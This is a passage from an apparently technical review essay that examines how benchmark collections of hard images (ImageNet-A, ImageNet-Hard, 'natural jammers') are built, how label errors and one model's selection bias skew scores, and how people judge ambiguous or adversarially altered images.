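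The volunteers removed 127 photographs, or 1.7%, because they showed several classes or an object nobody could recognise even after reading the label. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. The 1.7% figure may be too low, since people who already know the label may accept a picture they couldn't have identified without it.

Li and colleagues therefore also tested two people who didn't know the labels. The 600 test photographs had been cropped so that the object filled a typical share of the frame, and ResNet-50 still got them wrong. The two people scored 79.5% and 76.7%, and at least one of them was right about 553 of the 600. Most of the photographs contained enough information for someone to name the object, though a few of the correct answers might have been lucky guesses.

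### What later scores imply about ambiguity

Later classifiers have done far better on ImageNet-A. Li and colleagues cite a score of 83.7% for a larger network trained on a huge amount of extra data. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured 71.28% for CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, CLIP was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 (75.03% compared with 75.75%).

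Networks trained only on ImageNet have improved more slowly. In 2021, the best score Li and colleagues knew of was 53.95%, from their own system, which looked for objects before classifying them. In April 2026, *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* reported 55.5% for its EVT-L network. Researchers still use the collection to test robustness, as in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026).

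The smudged digits described earlier are 4s in 60% of cases and 9s in 40%, so the best possible classifier always answers 4. Its errors are therefore all 9s, and another equally good classifier would score 0% on a collection of them. If ImageNet-A consisted mainly of similarly ambiguous photographs, better networks would still score close to 0%.

If the photographs fit two classes equally well, a second network might break the ties in its own way and get about half of them right. A score near 50% therefore wouldn't rule out ambiguity by itself, but scores of 71% and 84% are much harder to explain this way. The choice of classes is further evidence against ambiguity, because a dragonfly and a skunk are easy to tell apart. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to explain most of ImageNet-A, though it may explain some of the photographs that the strongest networks still get wrong.

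The highest scores call for some caution because a network could have memorised the label of an ambiguous photograph. Li and colleagues warn that extra training data from the web may have a similar origin to ImageNet-A, which also came from the web. EVT-L and other networks trained only on ImageNet largely avoid this problem, but they score closer to 50%.

Taesiri and colleagues also ran CLIP on 36 framings of each photograph and counted a success if any of them gave the correct answer. CLIP succeeded on 97.16% of the photographs, while random guessing would have succeeded on at most 18%. This shows that the right framing often helps, but success on any one framing is a poor test for ambiguity, because different crops of a photograph that fits two classes may produce both answers, and one of them will match the label.

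### The effect of choosing images by one model's failures

A collection of one model's errors depends on that model as well as on the images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared the accuracy of 204 classifiers on ordinary and unusual photographs. On most of the unusual sets, accuracy rose steadily with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-A, classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 stayed near chance, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones. The change came at ResNet-50's level of accuracy because the photographs had been selected for being ones ResNet-50 misclassified.

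This selection can reverse the ranking of two models. AlexNet, a much older network, classified only 56.16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly in the tests by Taesiri and colleagues. On ImageNet-A it scored 1.75%, compared with 0.21% for ResNet-50. AlexNet scored higher because Hendrycks and colleagues hadn't removed the photographs it got right, not because it is better at recognising difficult objects.

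Taesiri and colleagues saw the same effect when they built ImageNet-Hard. They took images from several existing test sets and kept those that CLIP got wrong in all 324 framings they tried. CLIP scored 1.86% on this collection and ResNet-50 scored 14.74%, so CLIP trailed by 13 percentage points, whereas it led by 71 on the collection of ResNet-50's failures. Neither gap fairly measures how much better one model is than the other, because each collection was selected for one model's errors.

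Choosing images because a classifier got them wrong also raises the proportion with wrong labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images have wrong labels, and a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong on all 20. If the model correctly classifies 75% of the other 980 images, it will have 265 recorded errors, about 8% of them due to wrong labels. For a model that gets 95% of the others right, the share is 20 out of 69, or 29%. The share is higher because the better model makes fewer real mistakes, while the number of wrong labels stays the same.

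ImageNet-Hard had a serious label problem of this kind. After removing a few hundred obviously unusable images, Taesiri and colleagues had 13,630 left. They flagged 3,133 of these as doubtful, asked students to check them, and removed 2,280 as a result. They then dropped 370 images from pairs of overlapping classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are still faulty.

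In ImageNet-A, the useful part of the photograph is unusually often in the centre. Enlarging each photograph and cropping it to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. This gain isn't only a result of the images having been chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, since zooming towards the centre also raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32, a different kind of network, from 9.64% to 24.69%. Some of the progress on ImageNet-A may therefore come from better framing of the objects rather than better recognition of unusual ones.

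### Photographs that only a robust model gets right

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang and colleagues ran a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images to find where the two disagreed. Both networks were right about 33,071 images, only the standard one about 5,002, only the robust one about 2,140, and neither about 9,787.

Zhang and colleagues call the 5,002 images "spurious" because they think the standard network classified them correctly by relying on fragile patterns. They call the other 2,140 "jammed" because they think non-robust features in these unaltered photographs point to the wrong class, and the robust network succeeds where the standard one fails because it is less sensitive to those features. Both names imply an explanation, so "standard-only" and "robust-only" are safer.

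Ten years earlier, *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) defined a natural adversarial image as a misclassified photograph that is classified correctly after an imperceptible change. Zhang and colleagues use a similar working definition, calling an image "jammed" if a filter, crop or other change that preserves its meaning restores the correct answer. But they select the jammed group by comparing two networks, so an image can be included without meeting that definition.

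Two ordinary networks also disagree on many images, so the size of the robust-only group may not support their explanation. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two ResNet-152s that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If the differences were evenly split, each network alone was right on 5.2% of the validation images.

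Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) provide an even closer comparison in *ELODI*, a study of what happens when a company replaces one classifier with another. They found that an ordinary ResNet-18 was right and an ordinary ResNet-50 wrong on 4.30% of the same validation set. Their accuracies were 69.76% and 75.34%, close to the 70.4% and 76.15% of Zhang's robust and standard networks. The other shares in the last column follow from these figures by subtraction.

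| Which network is right | Standard and robust ResNet-50 (Zhang and colleagues) | Ordinary ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.14% | 65.46% |
| Only the more accurate network | 10.00% | 9.88% |
| Only the less accurate network | 4.28% | 4.30% |
| Neither | 19.57% | 20.36% |

The two columns are almost the same, although the second pair includes no robust network. A correction for accuracy leads to the same conclusion. Yan and colleagues divide the share of images that only network A gets right by the share expected if the two networks made independent errors:

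share right only for A / (accuracy of A × error rate of B)

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) still uses this measure. The measure is 25.0% for the ordinary pair and 0.0428 / (0.704 × 0.239), or about 25.5%, for the robust and standard networks.

Groups of equal size could still have different causes. The robust network may succeed on photographs with misleading fine detail, while ResNet-18 succeeds on others for unrelated reasons. But the 4.28% figure is not evidence of this, because ordinary disagreement would produce a group of the same size.

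Zhang and colleagues repeated the sorting with 17 robust networks of several designs and training strengths. Each time, the robust-only group contained between 3.14% and 5.28% of the images. They take this as a sign that the phenomenon is general, but ordinary disagreement is also general, so the consistent results don't help to choose between the explanations.

### Removing fine detail

Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine detail causes the errors by removing it. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into wave-like patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine texture. They then deleted every pattern that repeats more than 50 times across the 224-pixel picture (waves shorter than about 4.5 pixels). After this change, the standard network classified 31.8% of the robust-only images correctly, up from 0%. Its accuracy on the images both networks had got right fell from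 100% to 85.1%.

A stronger filter, which kept only patterns repeating up to 30 times, reduced accuracy on the standard-only images from 100% to 23.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail helps the network classify these images correctly but causes errors in the other group.

However, these starting points of 0% and 100% come from how Zhang and colleagues sorted the images. By definition, the standard network got every image in the robust-only group wrong and every image in the standard-only group right, so its accuracy could not fall on the first group or rise on the second.

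This effect can be large. Suppose a network's answers to 2,000 photographs depend on accidental details, so any slight change to a photograph gives the network a new 50% chance of being right. It gets 1,000 wrong at first. After a meaningless change to each photograph, it gets about 500 of those right, which raises its accuracy on them from 0% to 50%. Its accuracy on the other 1,000 falls from 100% to 50%. Its overall accuracy stays the same, and none of the photographs contains a misleading pattern.

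The filter didn't improve the standard network overall. It corrected about 680 errors in the robust-only group but introduced about 4,900 among the images both networks had got right. That doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, who claim only that fine detail is harmful in particular images. But to support that claim, the filter would need to help those images more than it helps others that the network gets wrong by a similarly narrow margin.

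They don't report the filter's effect on images that both networks got wrong. That result would help but couldn't settle the matter alone, because many of those images may be much harder or mislabeled. A better comparison would use images that the standard network gets wrong and a second standard network gets right. If filtering also corrected about 32% of those errors, the comparison with the robust network would have shown nothing special about fine detail.

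### Grafting fine detail onto another image

Zhang and colleagues also combined the fine detail of a robust-only image with the broad patterns of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the combined image the same wrong label as the robust-only image in only 0.17% of random pairs. When they split a robust-only image and reassembled it from its own components, the network kept its wrong label in 99.9% of cases, so the splitting and reassembly didn't cause the change.

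They infer "spectral-spatial locking" from this, meaning that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with particular shapes in its original picture. The experiment doesn't show that alignment is the reason, but it does rule out the simpler idea that each robust-only image contains fine detail strong enough to force the wrong label onto almost any photograph.

The choice of the second image could explain the low rate. Zhang and colleagues chose images that both networks had recognised. From broad patterns alone, the standard network still recognised 85.1% of such images but only 31.8% of robust-only images, so the broad patterns in robust-only images are much weaker evidence for the correct class. Fine detail would probably have less influence when moved from an image with weak evidence to one with strong evidence, even if alignment didn't matter.

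The experiment also lacks a baseline from ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues could graft the fine detail of correctly classified photographs onto the same pictures and count how often the label carries over. If it also carried over in about 0.2% of pairs, their result would only show that broad patterns dominate these combinations. Grafting onto pictures with equally weak broad evidence would be a fairer test of whether alignment matters.

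### Small crops and the turnover of errors

When Zhang and colleagues cropped the images towards the centre and enlarged them, the standard network's accuracy rose on the robust-only images and fell on the standard-only ones. The rise on the robust-only images occurred with all six resizing methods they tried. It also occurred when they painted over a 2% border without cropping, so resizing can't be the whole explanation.

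The painted border is a useful control, but it complicates the idea of locking, because the remaining fine detail still lines up with the remaining shapes. The misleading pattern might have been in the border, or the network's answer might have been so unstable that any small change could reverse it. Painting over an equally large area elsewhere in the picture would help distinguish these possibilities.

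Zhang and colleagues then cropped 2% from the edges of every image and re-sorted the whole set. In a run that tracked individual images, 738 of the 2,140 robust-only images left the group and 873 others joined it. They call this the "Substitution Paradox" because individual errors are easy to remove but the total hardly changes. They found similar turnover with mild filtering and on six other datasets.

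When images are near a decision boundary, a meaningless change can be expected to fix some errors and cause about as many new ones. In the example with 2,000 photographs, it fixes about 500 and causes about 500, because the change is equally likely to flip right and wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues are right that the crop moves errors to other images and doesn't remove the underlying weakness, but the same turnover would happen without any misleading fine detail.

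Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, provide a rough baseline for this instability. When they chose a random square from each photograph and moved it diagonally by one pixel, a standard ResNet-50's top prediction changed in 6.1% of cases. The 1,611 images that joined or left the robust-only group make up 3.2% of the validation set, even though a 2% crop is a larger change than one pixel. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a changed prediction can be wrong both before and after the shift, and an image's place in the group also depends on the robust network.

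The instability arises partly because these networks, at several stages, keep results from only some positions, such as every second one. If the picture moves by a pixel, different values may reach the next stage. This design fault can affect an answer even if the photograph contains no pattern that favours the wrong class.

An image can leave the robust-only group because the standard network becomes right or because the robust network becomes wrong. The total of 738 includes both kinds of change. Counting them separately would show how many of the standard network's errors the crop corrected.

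### Overlap between networks

If the photographs were the cause, different networks should produce largely the same robust-only group. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two groups by dividing the number of images in both by the number in at least one. The overlap was typically below 0.15 between networks of different designs, and between 0.40 and 0.47 when they kept the design the same and changed only how strongly they trained the robust network.

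The higher figures are hard to interpret because both groups in each comparison use the same standard network. Every image in either group is an error by that network, which makes a large overlap more likely. An overlap of 0.15 is low but above chance, since two unrelated groups that each contained about 4.5% of the images would overlap by only about 0.02. Some photographs are therefore hard for several standard networks, but most of the robust-only group depends on which networks are used.

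Zhang and colleagues accept this and describe the errors as a property of the model and the data together. They do not compare standard networks of the same design trained from different random starts. If the robust-only groups of such networks also overlapped very little, most of these errors would be model-specific defects, and the design would matter less than the individual training run.

Work on ordinary networks suggests that many disagreements between two classifiers come from individual training runs rather than from anything that all copies of a network learn. When Zhao and colleagues replaced both a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 with the average of eight separately trained copies, the share of images that ResNet-18 got right and ResNet-50 got wrong fell from 4.30% to 1.95%. The averages were also more accurate, but the share still fell by more than half after correcting for that.

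The same method could test Zhang and colleagues' explanation. If fine patterns in the photographs mislead standard networks in general, an average of many standard ResNet-50s should still get most of the robust-only images wrong. If the average gets most of them right, the errors came mainly from the one network Zhang and colleagues used.

Distance from the decision boundary can't explain all of these errors either. Zhao and colleagues found that some images change from right to wrong between two ordinary networks even though the first network was far from undecided. In the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 assigned an average probability of 0.517 to its wrong answers on robust-only images. That is high for a choice among 1,000 classes, but the average doesn't show how many errors were narrow and how many were confident.

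Trying many small random crops of each image would be more informative than trying one. If an image is near the decision boundary, the correct class should appear often, with no clear connection to which part of the picture is missing. If a local pattern causes the error, the network should keep predicting the same wrong class until a crop removes that pattern.

Hendrycks and colleagues used a simple version of this test when they selected photographs for ImageNet-A. They deleted a photograph if either ResNet-50 classified even one of ten crops correctly, which removed many of the unstable errors that could end up in a robust-only group. This may partly explain why ImageNet-A's errors recur in other networks while most robust-only errors do not.

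Real ambiguity could also produce robust-only images. If a photograph shows several objects, like the desk described earlier, the robust network may name the one in the recorded label while the standard network names another. Zhang and colleagues would count the photograph as jammed, although both answers are correct. A small crop or filter might easily switch the standard network's answer. When Taesiri and colleagues also accepted the labels from ImageNet-ReaL, a later relabelling that allows several labels per image, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.75% to 82.97%. Sorting the images again with those labels would show how much of the robust-only group remains.

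## How people judge the images that models get wrong

When two networks name different objects in the same photograph, researchers usually ask people whether both answers are acceptable. They either count many quick votes or ask a few experts to study the photograph. With either method, a photograph can seem ambiguous just because a viewer was careless or uninformed.

### Fifty votes per photograph

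For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and published the judgements as CIFAR-10H. Each of 2,571 online workers classified 200 images by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture in shuffled order. The team asked workers to be fast and accurate but set no time limit. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the team removed the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks.

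Each image received 51 votes on average, and its label distribution is each class's share of the votes. An image with 30 votes for "cat", 20 for "dog" and 1 for "deer" gets 59%, 39% and 2%. Peterson and colleagues use these shares to estimate P(y|x), the probability of each class given the image. About 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement.

The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small. People make so few mistakes on sharp photographs of distinct objects that 50 votes per image would reveal little. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from shrinking the images. The votes can also overstate the ambiguity that remains in the small images, as the comparison with an existing network's error rate showed.

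One or two dissenting votes are very weak evidence that an image is ambiguous. If 1% of clicks are slips, about 40% of perfectly clear images will get at least one wrong vote out of 51. Votes can also miss real but rare readings. If 2% of people would see a different class, about 36% of such images will get no votes for that class. A 30–20 split is much stronger evidence of ambiguity. Its standard error is large, at about 7 percentage points, but occasional slips can't produce a split that close.

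### Training on the votes

Most classifiers learn from a single label per image, so the image with 30 votes for "cat" would count as 100% cat. Peterson and colleagues instead trained networks to minimise

−Σ p_hum(y|x) log p_θ(y|x), summed over the classes y

where p_hum is the share of votes and p_θ is the network's probability. This loss, called cross-entropy, is lowest when the network gives the same 59%, 39% and 2% as the people did.

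Eight network designs were trained on 9,000 images at a time, once with ordinary labels and once with people's votes. Training with the votes raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images from 83.5% to 84.5%. On less similar photographs, such as gazelles that the network had to classify as deer, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right.

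A further comparison suggests that the votes weren't just noise. The team fine-tuned networks it had already trained on CIFAR-10, then measured how well they predicted people's votes on new images. For one design, VGG, the prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.54 after fine-tuning on ordinary labels, 0.42 when every image was labelled with its class's average votes, and 0.34 when each image was labelled with its own votes. Random slips on one image can't help to predict votes on another, so something in the individual images must have influenced the disagreement. That could be real ambiguity, or blur that made hurried workers guess.

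Training on the votes did little to protect the networks from attack. Under a one-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4, accuracy improved for five of the eight designs, and the largest gain was from 17% to 29%. The stepwise attack reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on ordinary labels and to 1% for those trained on the votes. A network can therefore learn where people disagree and still be easy to fool on images that people find clear.

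### Experts review a strong model's errors

Quick votes are less useful for ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are unfamiliar to most people. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had five reviewers examine every apparent error by ViT-3B, a network with three billion parameters. The errors came from about 20,000 validation images for which an earlier panel had recorded all the labels it considered acceptable. ViT-3B scored 96.3% on these images, with 676 apparent errors.

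In 221 cases, the network gave an answer that the earlier panel had never considered. All five reviewers judged each of these cases separately, then discussed any they disagreed on. A single reviewer sometimes noticed evidence that the other four had missed. After a majority vote, 140 of the 221 no longer counted as mistakes. The reviewers then re-examined the rest of the 676, including errors that the earlier panel had confirmed.

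Of the 676 answers that appeared to be wrong, 298 (44%) were correct, unclear, or impossible to mark as wrong because the recorded label was faulty. The panel classified about 40% of the other 378 (about 23% of the total) as "major" mistakes, which would be obvious to anyone who understood the classes. In one, the network called a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The rest (about 33% of the total) were "minor" mistakes, such as confusing two similar dog breeds, and even experts might dispute some of them.

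The 44% is an upper limit on the share of acceptable answers because it includes unclear cases and faulty labels. The breakdown is more detailed for a second network, Greedy Soups. Of its 198 new answers, the panel accepted 82 (41%) as correct and set aside 10 for problems with the image or label.

The reviewers could see the network's answer and its stated probability while they judged each picture, which may have made them more willing to accept the answer. Mixing in plausible wrong answers that no network had given would have shown how often the reviewers accepted a wrong suggestion. A separate limitation, which Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge, is that they didn't review images on which the network agreed with the recorded label, so they couldn't find cases where both were wrong.

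Some of the panel's decisions also depended on information outside the picture. ViT-3B labelled a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings as a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for photographs of its taxis, and found the same car model and licence-plate design. They concluded that the network was right. Most people who saw only the photograph would reasonably have been unsure.

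### Clear mistakes and conflicting labels

To separate clear mistakes from debatable ones, Vasudevan and colleagues assembled ImageNet-M, 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. CoCa, a model trained on images and text, classified 42 of them correctly after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The researchers had used an earlier version of CoCa to help select the images, so this isn't an independent test. Still, the result suggests that most of these images contain enough information for a classifier to label them correctly, as later scores on ImageNet-A suggested for the images in that collection.

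The training data probably explain some of these mistakes. One network classified a hammer as a shovel. The hammer was standing upright outdoors, and the ten training images that the network represented most similarly all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. People would agree that the image shows a hammer, but the network relied on a real pattern in its training data.

Vasudevan and colleagues also found 797 validation images with exact copies in the training set, always under a different label. ImageNet's makers had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes, so only copies with conflicting labels remained. These duplicates can't be used to estimate how often labels conflict in general. Of the 331 training copies the team could check, 219 (66%) had an acceptable label. A network that learned one of those labels would still be marked wrong for giving it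 to the validation copy.

Later work suggests that label errors are even more common in collections of difficult images. Guo traced 5,646 ImageNet-Hard images back to the ImageNet validation set. Among the 5,464 with a settled new annotation, 32% had no correct label. Similarly, raters in the earlier ReaL relabelling had rejected every proposed class for 39% of the traced images, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. Guo estimates that 36% of all ImageNet-Hard images have a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for errors the checks miss.

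Relabelling can also show that none of the available labels is right. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators re-examined images from 625 ImageNet classes and found that about 5% of the images had no correct label among the 1,000 classes. A classifier that must choose one of those classes will get such an image wrong, even if everyone can see what it shows. Vasudevan and colleagues give the example of a chinchilla that ViT-3B called a hamster. ImageNet has no chinchilla class.

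### Altered images at a glance

When people judge an altered image, the attack may have changed what the picture shows. Elsayed and colleagues tried to keep the original class recognisable while making the task hard enough for small effects to appear. They tested 38 people on three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing of the image. The person then had a little over two seconds to press a button for one of the two classes.

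Elsayed and colleagues designed the attack to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurred the edges of the picture roughly as the human eye does. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 32 out of 255, which is large enough to notice. As a control, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength and general appearance but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped version changed the predictions of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

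People made more errors with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one. This was true of 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage. Visual noise alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the errors, although an aligned perturbation might hide important parts of an animal more effectively than a flipped one.

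Another condition addressed that concern by leaving the correct answer out of the choices. People might see an aeroplane with a perturbation designed to make networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, they chose the target class more often than chance. Hiding part of the aeroplane wouldn't explain why they preferred "dog" to "cat", so the perturbation must have contained something that people associate with the target class.

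Elsayed and colleagues are confident that they fooled people without changing the images' true class, because viewers with unlimited time generally still saw the original class. They point out that this reasoning won't work for attacks that fool viewers with unlimited time. A study of such attacks would need a better source of true labels than human judgments of the images.

### Altered images without a time limit

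In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) let people look at pictures for as long as they wanted. With a large perturbation of 32, people distinguishing cats from dogs made errors on 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of controls with a flipped perturbation. The extra time didn't remove the effect completely, but Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the unflipped perturbation may have hidden useful details.

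Their main experiments used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 out of 255. The task was also different: people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who just preferred the sharper or less distorted picture would choose the same version in both kinds of block.

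With a change of only 2, people chose the version that matched the question in 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network that hadn't been used to create the images chose it in 85.3%. If the perturbation determined some answers and the rest were random guesses, it determined about 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's. The effect on people was small but reliable across 389 participants, and it grew with the size of the change.

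This result shows that people are sensitive to the perturbation, but not that they find the photograph ambiguous. Someone can think one picture of an omelette looks slightly more like a cat than another does without believing it shows a cat. When people classified altered pictures one at a time, they made relatively few errors, even with a change of 16.

The choice of images and answer options can also make people and networks appear to agree. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* earlier reported that people could often work out which label a network would give to a strange or altered image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found this agreement to be weak and attributed much of it to educated guesses from colour and other superficial clues. The agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled the choice of images and answers. Veerabadran and colleagues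 reduced the scope for such guesses by comparing two versions of one photograph, but they still required people to choose.

### Changes that may alter the true label

An attack on a robust network can produce images that people misclassify even when they aren't rushed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images under a strong attack with a limit of 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 images that the network got wrong and rated their confidence as low or high.

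The three people correctly labeled 64% of these images on average. They did about 25% worse than on the untouched versions, so the attack had removed or changed information they needed. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they seem to show an object of another class, and they call the rest ambiguous because no object is clear.

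If an attack alters a photograph of a horse so that both people and the network label it a deer, its label in the test is still "horse". People and the network are both wrong if the true label refers to the animal in front of the camera. But if it refers to what the altered picture shows, the attack has changed the true label and "deer" is correct.

Removing the invalid images raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. So about 28% of its errors under attack were on pictures that no longer clearly fitted their labels. People could still recognise the pictures behind the rest.

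Even the 28% may overstate the damage done by the attack. The network got 93.68% of the untouched images right, so it had already misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 before the attack. Images were classed as invalid based only on their altered versions, so some may have been unrecognisable from the start. The raters also knew the purpose of the study, and three raters are too few for a precise figure.

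Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full attacked test set, assuming they would correctly classify every image that the network did. This is close to the limit of about 90% that the researchers predict for networks with unlimited training. The match is suggestive, but the attack was designed to fool one particular network. An attack on a better network would produce different images, which people might find easier or harder to classify.

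Picture size may help explain why these results differ from those of the earlier experiments, where changes of 16 or even 32 rarely altered what unhurried people saw. Veerabadran and colleagues used pictures of at least 256 by 256 pixels, while CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 and so have much less detail to preserve the original class. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on standard ones. An attacker often has to change something people can recognise in order to change a robust network's answer.

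Other studies show why the size of a change isn't enough to predict its effect on people:

- In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers could tell that someone had altered an image more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Noticing a change doesn't mean seeing a different class.
- *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience who agreed with the attacker's label for images altered within the same limit. The audience chose from a short list of classes, so this was a demonstration more than an experiment.
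- In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs covered with geometric patterns, which are much more obvious than 8/255 noise. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty.

### Look-alikes and classes without clear borders

Some classification problems may have no fully robust solution. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov calls two inputs Doppelgängers if a person can't tell them apart at a given moment. A classifier is "perceptually regular" if it always gives Doppelgängers the same label. A problem is well defined if some perceptually regular classifier uses all the required labels.

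The argument depends on the fact that A may look the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different. Suppose people can't distinguish two lights when one is less than 10% brighter than the other. Ten steps of about 7.2% double the brightness, yet each light looks identical to the one before it.

If a classifier calls the first light "dim" and the last one "bright", its answer has to change somewhere along the chain, between two lights that look the same. Moving the border only changes which pair is split. Kamberov proves more generally that if chains of indistinguishable inputs connect everything, any classifier with at least two classes gives different labels to some pair of look-alikes, so robust training cannot prevent this.

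If the chains leave separate groups, a regular classifier can exist as long as there are at least as many groups as labels. With three groups and two labels, for example, the classifier has to keep each group whole and put two of them in the same class.

Whether the result applies to photographs depends on which images count as possible inputs. If every grid of pixels counts, someone could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog one brightness level at a time, with each step too small to see. Any classifier that tells cats from dogs would have to give different labels to two images that look the same. If only real photographs count, there may be gaps between cats and dogs that no series of such small steps can cross. Kamberov doesn't establish whether ImageNet has such gaps.

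Even where the result applies, it guarantees only that some such pairs exist. Such a pair might lie halfway between a cat and a dog, where few people would expect a reliable answer. An error on a clear photograph of a cat needs another explanation unless a short chain leads from it to the other class. Kamberov notes that people can easily tell most known adversarial images from the originals, so most ordinary attacks don't produce Doppelgängers.

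He also proves a result about very accurate classifiers for well-defined problems. Suppose the look-alikes of any input make up at least 1% of its class. A classifier that gets more than 99% of every class right can't be wrong about a whole group of look-alikes, so every input it misclassifies has a look-alike that it classifies correctly. Improving its accuracy is then the only way to make it more robust. But the look-alikes of one photograph are probably a tiny fraction of all photographs in its class, in which case the required accuracy would be far above 99%.

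Ambiguity in Kamberov's sense depends on what an observer can distinguish, not on whether the true class is uncertain. In the drawn-curve experiments, two pictures could look identical even though a program could determine that only one curve crossed itself. Similarly, a light meter could easily sort lights into those above and below 150. Kamberov's result therefore limits how closely a classifier can agree with human perception, but not how accurate it can be when better measurements can determine the label.

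### When disagreement is evidence of ambiguity

Researchers have long disagreed about how to handle conflicting votes. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes an influential 1979 method that treats disagreement as a nuisance and estimates one true label along with each annotator's reliability. Later work treats disagreement as informative. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree because a concept is ambiguous, the spread of their labels is the ground truth, not an approximation of it.

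That position is most convincing when no further fact could settle the question. If experts split 60:40 over the species of a bird in a photograph, however, a genetic test could still show which group was right. The split would describe the experts' conclusions but might be a poor estimate of how often birds that look like this belong to each species.

Haste and inattention can split people's answers just as ambiguity does. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), 400 people classified digits generated to be uncertain or to divide classifiers, and researchers excluded 154 of them (38.5%) for failing attention checks. The share excluded from CIFAR-10H was about 0.5%, but the tasks and checks differed, so the CIFAR-10H workers weren't necessarily more careful. Those workers earned $1.50 and took 15 minutes on average for 200 images, which leaves less than 4.5 seconds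 per image. Showing people the most disputed images again, with more time and better pay, would reveal how much of the disagreement was due to haste.

Expertise matters more for some classes than for others. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the best human labeller in Vasudevan and colleagues' comparison scored 99.0% on objects but 95.4% on living things. The model ViT-3B scored 98.1% on objects and 97.4% on living things. Many of the animals the labeller got wrong must therefore have been identifiable from the photograph. A vote among people who can't distinguish the species would make such pictures seem more ambiguous than they are.

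Unclear class definitions are harder to deal with, because more time or expertise doesn't remove the disagreement. In the example that gave the ImageNet review its title, the recorded label was "dough" and the network predicted "bagel". Everyone can see the same ring of unbaked dough, and a sharper photograph wouldn't help. The picture fits both classes, but a rule about when dough becomes a bagel would settle which label is correct.

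Despite these problems, votes can be a useful first screen. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), three experts estimated the probability that sampled objects belonged to a given class. They typically gave 0.75 to 0.85 for objects that the crowd's votes had marked as clear, 0.4 to 0.5 for ambiguous ones and 0.15 to 0.3 for incorrect ones. But these are averages, so they don't show that the votes were right about any particular object.

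Agreement among people is good evidence that a picture contains enough visible information to suggest one class, but it doesn't show that a feature only the model uses is useless. For example, people would agree that the CIFAR-10 dogs relabelled as frogs were dogs, yet the perturbations in those pictures helped a new network learn to recognize real frogs.

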